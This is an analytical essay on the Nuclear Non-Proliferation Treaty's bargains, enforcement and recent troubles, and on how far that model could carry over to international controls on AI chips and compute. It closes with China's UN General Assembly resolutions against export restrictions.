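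Verdier turns this situation into a mathematical model in which the nuclear powers buy other states' right to arm. Let *z* be how intense a country's rivalry with its neighbour is, *c* the cost of building the bomb, and *d* the punishment for staying outside the treaty. The country joins if the reward, *a*, satisfies

*a ≥ z − c − d*

With a rivalry of 10, a bomb that costs 3 and a punishment of 2, the reward has to be at least 5. The country might still take the reward and cheat. If *q* is the chance that inspectors miss the cheating, the penalty needed to deter it is

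*s = q(z − c)/(1 − q) + d*

If inspectors miss half of all cheats, the penalty for cheating in this example has to be 9. Raising the punishment for outsiders from 2 to 4 reduces the necessary reward to 3 but increases the necessary penalty for cheats to 11. Harsher treatment of outsiders brings in states that are more reluctant to join and more tempted to cheat. The model helps explain why Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all signed the treaty and then, by Verdier's account, began to break it.

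The model also explains why the superpowers combined a treaty with private deals. Suppose that ten states would join for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and that negotiating any agreement costs 4. With a single treaty, the superpowers must pay every state 10, for a total of 104 including negotiation. Ten separate deals cost 95. A treaty that pays every state 4, with private deals to make up the difference for the six that require more, costs 89. The tenth state adds 14 to that total, its reward of 10 plus 4 to negotiate its private deal. If each member is worth only 13 to the superpowers, they do better to leave that state out and punish it.

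Verdier tested the argument against the ratification dates of up to 157 countries. Those in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than similar countries without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent. Countries also seemed more willing to ratify after their neighbours had, though this result was statistically weak. The total number of members made no noticeable difference, so there is little sign that governments joined just because others were joining.

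The figures give the model only qualified support, because neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect until Verdier allowed for the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Members of the pact were slower to ratify the NPT, and he had no ready explanation for this. Perhaps Latin American governments saw less need for the NPT because they already had their own nuclear-free zone.

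Argentina and Brazil also built trust through a bilateral arrangement on nuclear energy before either joined the NPT in the 1990s, according to work by Tatiana Coutto discussed in Gavin and colleagues. This is good evidence for restraint between neighbours, but it suggests that some neighbours could manage without the treaty.

### Reactors and fuel

Many early members of the treaty had no plans to build a bomb and no disputes in which one would help. Verdier names Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco, which could get American fuel for research reactors by signing. They would probably have joined even if the treaty had offered them less.

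At first, though, access to nuclear trade gave countries only a weak reason to join. A member had to accept inspectors at all its peaceful nuclear plants. A country outside the treaty could buy a foreign reactor by accepting inspections of that one plant and its fuel, and keep the rest of its programme closed. Holdouts could therefore buy on easier terms than members. The United States and the Soviet Union, which dominated the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977, reduced this advantage by demanding inspections of a buyer's whole programme.

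India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They drew up a list of sensitive exports and conditions for selling them. France was a founder although it was outside the treaty. The suppliers soon fell out because France, West Germany and others wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. It became active again after the 1991 Gulf War exposed how much Iraq had managed to buy. From 1992, members would make major nuclear sales to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted inspections of its whole programme.

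Verdier estimates that countries ratified the treaty at half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the nuclear suppliers were divided. Many joined in the following years, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, South Africa and Algeria. The timing fits an explanation based on trade, but the Cold War was also ending, apartheid was collapsing, and civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil were settling old rivalries, so it is hard to tell how much the suppliers' new rules contributed.

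According to Gavin and colleagues, Dane Swango's research on American policy finds that the United States gave up little by accepting Article IV, which raises another doubt about whether nuclear trade was part of a bargain. The United States had already been helping other countries with nuclear energy, and afterwards it still chose whom to help according to its wider interests. Still, an importer could value a promise that required very little of the exporter.

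### Pressure from the superpowers

In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a plant from France that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction in South Korea, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase. Much the same happened in Taiwan.

The Soviet Union sometimes helped the United States apply such pressure. In the late 1970s, it spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the South African desert and alerted the United States, which pressed South Africa to stop, according to *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021).

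In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that cooperation between the superpowers was central to the treaty's success. In their account, the superpowers could coerce a few determined states only because most others complied willingly. The willing states could accept the treaty because they expected the superpowers to stop the rest from getting nuclear weapons. Each superpower also needed the other's cooperation, because if only one held back, the other could gain by arming its own allies.

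Their evidence comes from the negotiations and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They find that the superpowers coordinated their pressure and generally did not help each other's unruly clients get a bomb. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical studies had doubted this. In their account, both superpowers changed policy in the 1960s after seeing how the bomb made their allies, France and China, harder to manage.

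The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes that cause in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), a set of scholarly reviews. He thinks the Soviet Union cared far more about West Germany than about China, and that the United States became more cautious once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. He sees non-proliferation as partly a product of the wider thaw between the superpowers. *Into the bargain* argues that the influence ran mostly the other way, from nuclear diplomacy to the thaw.

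Nuti also cites research showing that Soviet non-proliferation policy was selective. One Soviet diplomat at the UN called the treaty a measure against West Germany and said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The Americans made similar exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan they needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, said that they would set aside objections to its nuclear programme "for the time being".

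Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, gives the treaty a smaller part in a longer American campaign. He argues that since 1945 the United States has used treaties, alliances, sanctions and even the threat of preventive attack to stop both friends and enemies from getting the bomb. His evidence is mainly historical, from archives and recent scholarship. His argument is most persuasive on allies, because a government that cared only about containing the Soviet Union might have welcomed nuclear-armed friends on Soviet borders.

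Gavin probably overstates how steady the policy was. In the late 1950s the Eisenhower administration began sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and Nuti notes that American control over some of these weapons became dangerously weak. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's collection, points out that the Johnson administration, while promoting the treaty, claimed in its own papers an unbroken policy against proliferation. It left out the Atoms for Peace programme, through which the United States had spread nuclear technology abroad.

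Countries with neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb gave up little by signing the treaty, and access to fuel or a neighbour's promise to do the same was probably enough to persuade them. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan were harder to persuade because they had the money to build a bomb and dangerous neighbours. American protection and threats probably influenced them more than anything in the treaty's text.

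### The 1995 extension

The treaty's original 25-year term ended in 1995. On 11 May that year, a conference in New York extended it indefinitely without a vote. The non-nuclear states could instead have renewed it for another fixed period and demanded progress on disarmament before renewing it again.

In return, the members got stronger reviews of the treaty, disarmament aims that included a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The five nuclear-weapon states also renewed their security assurances. States signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been created.

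*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 decision to extend the treaty, attributes that decision to American power after the Cold War. Countries that resisted American pressure could no longer turn to Moscow, and the United States was able to entrench a treaty that many governments considered unjust. The voting rule also helped, because Article X let a majority decide for all the members, so a small group of opponents could not block the extension.

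### "Nuclear apartheid"

India refused to sign the treaty. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister who soon became foreign minister, explained why in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. He argued that the five nuclear powers told other countries they did not need nuclear weapons while relying on the same weapons for their own safety. If deterrence had kept the peace in the West, he saw no good reason to think it would fail in Asia. India had a nuclear-armed China on one side and a Pakistan that had Chinese help on the other. In his view, the treaty's 1995 extension had made the five powers' privileges permanent. Singh wanted either worldwide disarmament or equal and legitimate security for all.

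India's complaint is hard to dismiss because the treaty decides who may have nuclear weapons by when a state first tested one, regardless of its conduct. China is a lawful nuclear power because it tested a bomb in 1964, even though it helped Pakistan and stayed outside the treaty until 1992. India could have a perfect record on exports and still never qualify. Thakur, Boulden and Weiss (2008), three scholars of the United Nations, also described the result as "nuclear apartheid" and concluded that the treaty had outlived its usefulness.

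Defenders of the treaty reply that the inequality already existed, because five states had the bomb. Without a treaty, many more countries would probably have acquired it, putting weak countries in greater danger. The comparison with apartheid is also imperfect, because black South Africans never consented to their position, while Germany, Japan and Sweden chose to join as non-nuclear members. Their consent is a good reason for them to stay, but the argument is weaker for India, which never agreed to the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

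A second reply relies on Article VI, under which the five recognized nuclear-weapon states are supposed to negotiate the elimination of their arsenals. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly through agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026. None of the five is close to giving up its weapons, and Verdier concludes that the superpowers never kept their promise.

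Verdier defends the inequality on different grounds. He argues that American and Soviet security guarantees persuaded many countries to do without the bomb, and that those guarantees would lose credibility if the guarantors were seriously disarming. In his view, the superpowers could not disarm as India asked without unsettling existing members. He points to the years around 1991, when Moscow's guarantees lost credibility and then ended, and North Korea, Iraq and Iran sped up their nuclear programmes. If he is right, the treaty's promise of disarmament conflicts with the guarantees that protect its members, and Singh had good reason to doubt that the five nuclear powers meant to disarm.

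### Those outside, and the exception for India

India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, and argued that it owed only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The other members have never formally decided whether this was valid, and the UN still counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 members. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty, which it has not done.

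The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* argues that a state can withdraw its consent to a rule after accepting it, so a treaty lasts only as long as its members find it worth keeping.

India got a better deal than North Korea. In 2005 the United States offered it civilian nuclear trade, which meant persuading the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive its rule against such trade. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, admit IAEA inspectors to the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The group works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had strong doubts, but all 45 members agreed to it in September 2008. India could then buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons.

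The exemption fits poorly with Verdier's theory, published that summer. His model predicts that states that would require too many concessions to join will face punishment for staying out. India's punishment lasted over thirty years and ended when Washington wanted closer relations with a large democracy on China's border. The exemption helped non-proliferation by putting more Indian reactors under inspection. But it also gave India, which had never joined the treaty, much of what Article IV offers to countries that renounce the bomb, and Pakistan soon asked for the same treatment.

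China, which had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, reluctantly accepted the exemption for India. When India applied for full membership in 2016, China led the opposition on the ground that India had not signed the NPT. China had once called the treaty a plot, but now used it to keep a rival out of the group.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members met in New York in the spring of 2026 for their eleventh review of the treaty. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of a final document, but members didn't reach consensus on any of them. The two previous conferences had also failed, in 2015 over the Middle Eastern zone and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

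The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that members could not agree on a paragraph stating that Iran had broken its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. Viet then asked for agreement on procedures for future reviews, and Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) puts more of the blame on the United States, which insisted on the references to Iran. The article also accuses the five nuclear-weapon states of refusing to compromise. The document that members failed to adopt was modest and mostly repeated promises from 1995, 2000 and 2010.

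The failure did not change any state's legal duties, and delegates still expressed support for the treaty. But it suggests that the great powers no longer cooperate on enforcement as the United States and the Soviet Union once did. Bell and colleagues (2023) had already argued that US leverage over potential nuclear states was declining, and that the United States would have to "pay more" for future agreements.

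Iran may be the next state to test the treaty. Its members of parliament debated leaving in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported that Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, had said parliament could quickly pass a law on withdrawal once the country's leaders decided on it. The other members would then have three months to persuade Iran to stay, but they could not vote to block its withdrawal.

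## Which parts of the nuclear bargain carry over to chips?

Several proposals for worldwide rules on AI chips take the NPT and its inspectors as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites them as a precedent for a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would prevent very large AI training runs anywhere in the world. The comparison works fairly well for supply, since a few firms control scarce equipment with both civil and military uses, but much less well for the bargain that brought states into the treaty.

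| Feature | Nuclear weapons under the NPT | AI chips | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and the tools to make them | Largely |
| Suppliers | A limited group of exporting states | Leading firms in five places | Yes, for now |
| Civil and military use | Power stations and bombs | Almost any computing task, including weapons design | Yes, but with far more civil uses |
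| Privileged class | Five states, including China | No agreed class, and China is the target | No |
| Rival great powers | Both wanted to stop the spread | One restricts the other | No |
| Benefits for other members | Civil technology and a promise of disarmament | Nothing guaranteed | Not yet |
| Forbidden use | Making a nuclear explosive | No agreed definition | Only partly |
| What the rule limits | Whether a state has the weapon | How much computing power it has | No |

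### Uranium and computing power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", because more computing power makes a more capable model, just as more fissile material makes a bigger explosion. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests. But better training methods let later developers reach the same score with less computing power.

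An appendix to Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares enriching uranium with training AI models. Miners extract uranium ore and turn it into a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent to about 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations, or about 90 per cent for bombs. In AI, factories turn silicon into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may or may not reach a dangerous level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both need large plants that outsiders can watch. Belfield, a co-author, uses the same comparison in his own proposal. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the biggest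 nuclear power stations produce.

The comparison is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In AI training, data is the material being processed, and chips do the processing. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The NPT left open whether its members have a right to enrichment plants, but a chip treaty would have to settle the equivalent question at the start.

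Belfield thinks the supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear goods, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, while each nuclear dual-use good has 6 to 59 makers. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, a nuclear good with six makers would score about 1,670 if they had equal market shares, and a chip step with three equal firms would score about 3,330. Real market shares are unequal, so the actual nuclear scores would be somewhat higher.

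These numbers slightly overstate how concentrated chip supply is relative to nuclear supply. The nuclear figures count makers of supporting goods such as special steels and pumps, whereas enriched uranium itself comes mainly from four companies. The chip monopolies may also not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that new factories in restricted countries and methods for spreading training over many sites could weaken the suppliers' control by sometime between 2032 and 2036.

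Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in one clear respect. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, but AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a buyer cannot stay competitive by stockpiling them. Belfield also notes that the most advanced AI chips are only about one in 400,000 chips, so a treaty could leave nearly all ordinary electronics alone.

The best-known critics of the analogy doubt that anyone can withhold computing power. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no input as controllable as plutonium or enriched uranium. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips, the likelihood that Chinese firms will learn to make their own, and better algorithms that reduce the need for chips. They are right about the trend, but they overstate how naturally scarce nuclear material is. Many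 countries have uranium ore, but most can't enrich it. Enrichment is a manufacturing skill, like chipmaking, and Pakistan and North Korea both acquired it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the comparison between chips and nuclear bombs "lousy", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026). He has a commercial interest in rejecting the comparison, but he is right that a chip does not destroy anything by itself.

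A bigger problem for the analogy is that AI models can be copied. Sastry and colleagues observe that bomb designs have often leaked without giving the recipient a bomb, because the recipient still needed the nuclear material. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who obtains them has the finished product. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a country could comply fully with a chip treaty and still use a powerful model that somebody else trained and published. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium, because they are not radioactive.

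Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style rules may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training the largest models probably meets these conditions today, but running a published model may not. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer draws on the governance of genetic engineering instead.

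### Who would be in the privileged class?

The NPT gives special status to states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and a chip treaty could copy the method. It might give special status to every state whose companies had trained an advanced model before 1 January 2027. The United States and China would both qualify, and perhaps France and Britain, depending on how the treaty defined "advanced". The Netherlands and Taiwan probably would not, even though the treaty would depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Governments that already resent American direction of their exports would have to accept a lower status as well.

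Such a cutoff would give China a reason to sign, though a weaker one than it had with the NPT in 1992. China could already build its own warheads by then, so legal recognition without compulsory inspections was a good offer. The NPT never obliged the United States to sell China weapons technology, and the CoCom embargo continued for the treaty's first 24 years. Washington could try the same arrangement with chips, recognising China as an AI power while still refusing to supply it. But China depends on foreign lithography, so recognition without supply would be worth much less to it.

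If the privileged class contained only the United States and its allies, China would be in the position India rejected, and it would have more power to resist than India had.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the IAEA reserves some board seats for countries with advanced nuclear programmes and others for particular regions. A chip agency could likewise give leading AI states more say without giving them a separate set of rights. This might help with the Dutch complaint about decisions made in Washington, but a board seat would not entitle a country to buy chips.

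A universal chip regime would need the great powers to share a purpose. Petrovics (2026) argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that cooperation between the superpowers underpinned the nuclear regime and that their growing rivalry now erodes it. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, but it is hard to name a country that Washington and Beijing both want to keep short of computing power. The US and China probably both fear terrorists with powerful AI, as they feared terrorists with nuclear weapons when they voted for Resolution 1540. But terrorists are more likely to download a model than to build a data centre, so limiting chip sales would do little to reduce that danger.

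### What would the other states receive?

A nuclear supplier can sell a country a power reactor without selling it a bomb, but a chip supplier cannot separate civil goods from military ones, because a hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory may all want the same chip. A treaty that withheld chips from most of its members would therefore also deny them the civil benefit.

The privileged states could offer the results of AI instead. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests sharing safe applications as an incentive to join. A member might get cheap access to medical or translation software that runs on models in American or Chinese data centres. Governments that want their own AI industry would see this as a poor substitute, and the host country could cut them off. The United States had similar power over nuclear fuel, but a country could store fuel for several years, while a host can end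 access to a remote model in a minute.

The offer would also have to compete with models that are already free. Lawfare reports that Chinese models with published weights made up under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, in late 2024. In 2026 they made up about 61 per cent of usage among the top models there. OpenRouter's customers are self-selected and probably care a lot about price, so the figure overstates China's share of the whole market. It still shows that a country outside a chip treaty would have plenty of AI to use.

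Rival suppliers can still reach an agreement. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, and soon afterwards the two rivals worked together to create the IAEA, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Both countries could attach conditions to later deliveries of reactors and fuel, and chip suppliers could do the same with the next generation of chips. But nobody can attach new conditions to a model that users have already downloaded.

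Many states joined the NPT as much to restrain their neighbours as to get reactors. Sweden, for example, worried about a West German bomb. Chips have raised no closely comparable fear so far, because a neighbour's large data centre may be a commercial threat but does not endanger a capital city. That could change if advanced models become effective weapons for attacking banks and power grids, a danger that Lawfare takes seriously even while criticising the chip controls. Governments might then value a rule that bound their neighbours, but it would have to cover stolen and published models as well as chips.

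### Can inspectors tell civil from forbidden use?

An IAEA inspector can take a sample from an enrichment plant and measure whether it is closer to reactor fuel or to bomb material. Countries argue about what lies between, but the measurement is not in doubt. With chips, an inspector can't tell by looking at a processor whether it was used to train a model to design missiles or to fold proteins.

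A treaty could instead ban training runs that use more than a set number of operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals for a first limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twice that many, by Belfield's figures. Such a limit would apply equally to every country, but it would not separate good uses from bad ones, so it would ban a large model for medical research and allow a small one for designing weapons.

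Inspectors would still have to measure the size of training runs. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work in a data centre with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Researchers obtained that result with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who try to hide their work. An operator could also divide a large training run into smaller jobs. Training BLOOM, an open model, took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which a developer could in theory present as 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> each.

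A developer can also train a large "teacher" model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. If the treaty covered only models in public use, this would be legal.

The limit would also need constant revision. The IAEA can go on using 8 kilograms of plutonium as its estimate for a first bomb because physics does not change. Training methods, however, improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. Each revision would change what every member may do, and governments would have to accept it quickly, although they took ten months to settle the final text of the NPT.

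Mauricio Baker, who has studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI, is more hopeful. He argues that, with preparation, governments could reduce verification problems to a level they have managed in nuclear agreements. This is plausible for counting chips and finding large data centres. It is less convincing for judging what the chips are for, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives military use as a main reason for the controls.

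### China already has advanced AI

The NPT could draw a sharp line because having one bomb is very different from having none. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI is "continuous", so a state with a better model or more chips has an advantage of degree. They acknowledge that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might one day give its first owner a lasting lead.

It is too late for a rule to keep China from having advanced AI. Lawfare places several Chinese models at or near the frontier, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further. The controls can still limit how many experiments Chinese laboratories run, how large their models are and how many customers they serve. It is hard to tell whether the controls have failed, as Lawfare infers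 from the narrowing gap, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought every chip they wanted.

Verdier's model of the NPT helps show why a bargain would then need a larger reward. In the earlier example, a state would join for a reward of 5, partly because joining saved it the 3 that a bomb would cost. If it had already built the bomb, joining would save it nothing, and the reward would have to rise to 8. China has similarly already paid for its laboratories, engineers and chip factories. The example leaves out running costs, which are high in AI, so the real difference would be smaller.

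For the United States and China, a limit on chip quantities would resemble the treaties in which Washington and Moscow capped their own arsenals more than it would the NPT. Those treaties had only two parties, each able to count the other's missiles and bombers. They also allowed both sides roughly equal numbers, whereas the chip controls exist to prevent that kind of equality.

### A counterpart to disarmament

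In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, and the other members have waited more than fifty years for results. States considering limits on chips would know that history and would probably ask for a firmer commitment.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closest to proposing a disarmament clause. Members would cap the size of training runs, locate their existing AI chips and bring them together where inspectors could monitor them. The leading states would accept limits at the beginning, whereas the NPT left theirs to later talks. This would answer India's complaint that the NPT lets the strong restrain everyone except themselves. The United States would give up the most, since American companies own so much of the hardware. Because data centres earn income and nuclear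 warheads don't, data centre owners would resist far more than the people running a missile base could.

Chips also have an advantage over warheads, because a government that stops buying them falls behind without having to dismantle anything. A treaty could therefore grant buying privileges for three or four years at a time and let them lapse if the holder broke its promises. NPT members had similar leverage until 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

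The inequality could also shrink if more countries were allowed to have advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with common norms on its use and a share of the benefits for others. The NPT's drafters could not have offered more countries the bomb without defeating the treaty's purpose. Most governments do not regard another country's possession of advanced AI as a danger in itself, so a chip agreement has more room to admit states to the privileged group, though it is unclear whether the United States would admit China.

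### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. The review also cites critics of the analogy, who object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments disagree about the danger and have not been alarmed by any event as they were by Hiroshima.

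Hatz thinks these objections often miss the point, because many researchers do not use the NPT or the IAEA as a template. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite old plans for international control to show that governments have considered radical ideas. Researchers can also learn from a difference between the two fields if it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

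This defends the research well, but it gives little support for copying the treaty. Most of the analyses of an "IAEA for AI" in her review stress the limits of that model, and several recommend combining features of different institutions. Her method also favours the analogy somewhat, because writers who consider it useless were less likely to enter the sample. She included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, and left out those that discussed the comparison without studying any nuclear history or theory.

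### Did the NPT look impossible too?

Supporters of a chip treaty can reply that people once expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The obstacles to a treaty then included a hostile China, a reluctant France and two superpowers that had nearly gone to war over Cuba the year before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons.

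The reply is a good reason not to call a chip treaty impossible, but the same history includes a universal plan that failed, the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

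China has good reason to see the chip controls as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, since American officials have openly said they want to stay ahead. Its position is stronger than Moscow's was in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb. That might bring serious talks sooner, because the United States has no monopoly to preserve. A frightening accident could also change both governments' views quickly, much as the Cuban missile crisis made the superpowers more willing to negotiate. There is little sign yet that either government's interests have changed.

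Negotiators also have less time than they did for the NPT. Twenty-two years passed between the Baruch Plan and the NPT, and the same interval from the first chip controls would end in 2044. Ansari estimates that the suppliers' hold on advanced chips could weaken a decade before that. The more ambitious devices for checking how a chip is used would take roughly six to eight years to develop and install widely. Negotiators can learn from the NPT and might work faster than their predecessors did, but if they wait for the great powers' interests to converge, the suppliers may by then have lost the control over chips that the bargain depends on.

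## What has the UN General Assembly said about export controls?

China has asked the UN General Assembly four times since 2021 to criticise export restrictions in general, and the Assembly has agreed each time. Nobody has asked it to endorse the chip controls. It did endorse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, with both superpowers in favour and only four states against.

The resolution's title is "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". China submits it to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. All 193 UN members have a vote in the committee, and if it approves a draft, they vote again some weeks later in a plenary meeting of the Assembly.

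### What the resolution asks for

The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), a report by the First Committee, contains the full text of the third version. Most of that text is a 22-paragraph preamble in which the Assembly expresses views. The Assembly calls for action only in the three operative paragraphs at the end.

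The eighteenth paragraph of the preamble is the most relevant to the chip controls. In it, the Assembly notes with concern "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" of materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries. It objects in particular to unilateral coercive measures that violate international law, and to attempts to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements", which presumably means groups such as Wassenaar. The Assembly then says that universal and non-discriminatory agreements are the best answer to proliferation, and that the control groups should be transparent, inclusive and careful not to deny developing countries what they need.

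The first operative paragraph urges governments to promote peaceful cooperation and "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken". The United States can reply that it never undertook to sell anyone AI chips, which weakens the appeal. The second encourages more talks on access to technology, possibly leading to "guiding principles". The third puts the subject on the agenda again for 2026.

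The resolution mentions neither chips nor the United States, and it does not define "undue" or "peaceful." If Washington refused to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company because the army might rent them, officials on both sides could cite the resolution, the Chinese to call the refusal undue and the Americans to call it prudent.

The resolution's boldest claim is in its preamble, where the Assembly recognises an "inalienable right" of all states to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. The wording closely follows Article IV of the NPT, but the treaty limits the exchange to nuclear energy and gives the right to states that have renounced nuclear weapons or promised not to spread them. The resolution extends the right to every peaceful technology and attaches no comparable duties, although the Assembly adds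 that nobody should abuse the right for proliferation.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that a right to peaceful trade in technology already exists in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, and in earlier UN resolutions. The three treaties protect peaceful trade in their own fields, but none covers processors or lithography machines. A general right to buy chips would therefore have to rest on the resolutions, which are not binding.

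### The four adoptions

According to UN General Assembly records, the 2021 result was 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, and the 2024 result was 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. The last column below counts the rest of the 193 members.

| Plenary vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 7 December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
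| 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |
| 3 December 2026 | Adopted, figures not announced by China | | | |

China gained 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, while the number of votes against stayed the same. On balance, 19 of the added votes came from governments that had not voted in 2021, and only 8 came from governments that had abstained. The Assembly held that first vote on Christmas Eve, which may explain some of the absences. The totals do not show which countries switched from abstaining to yes, and a few may have moved the other way.

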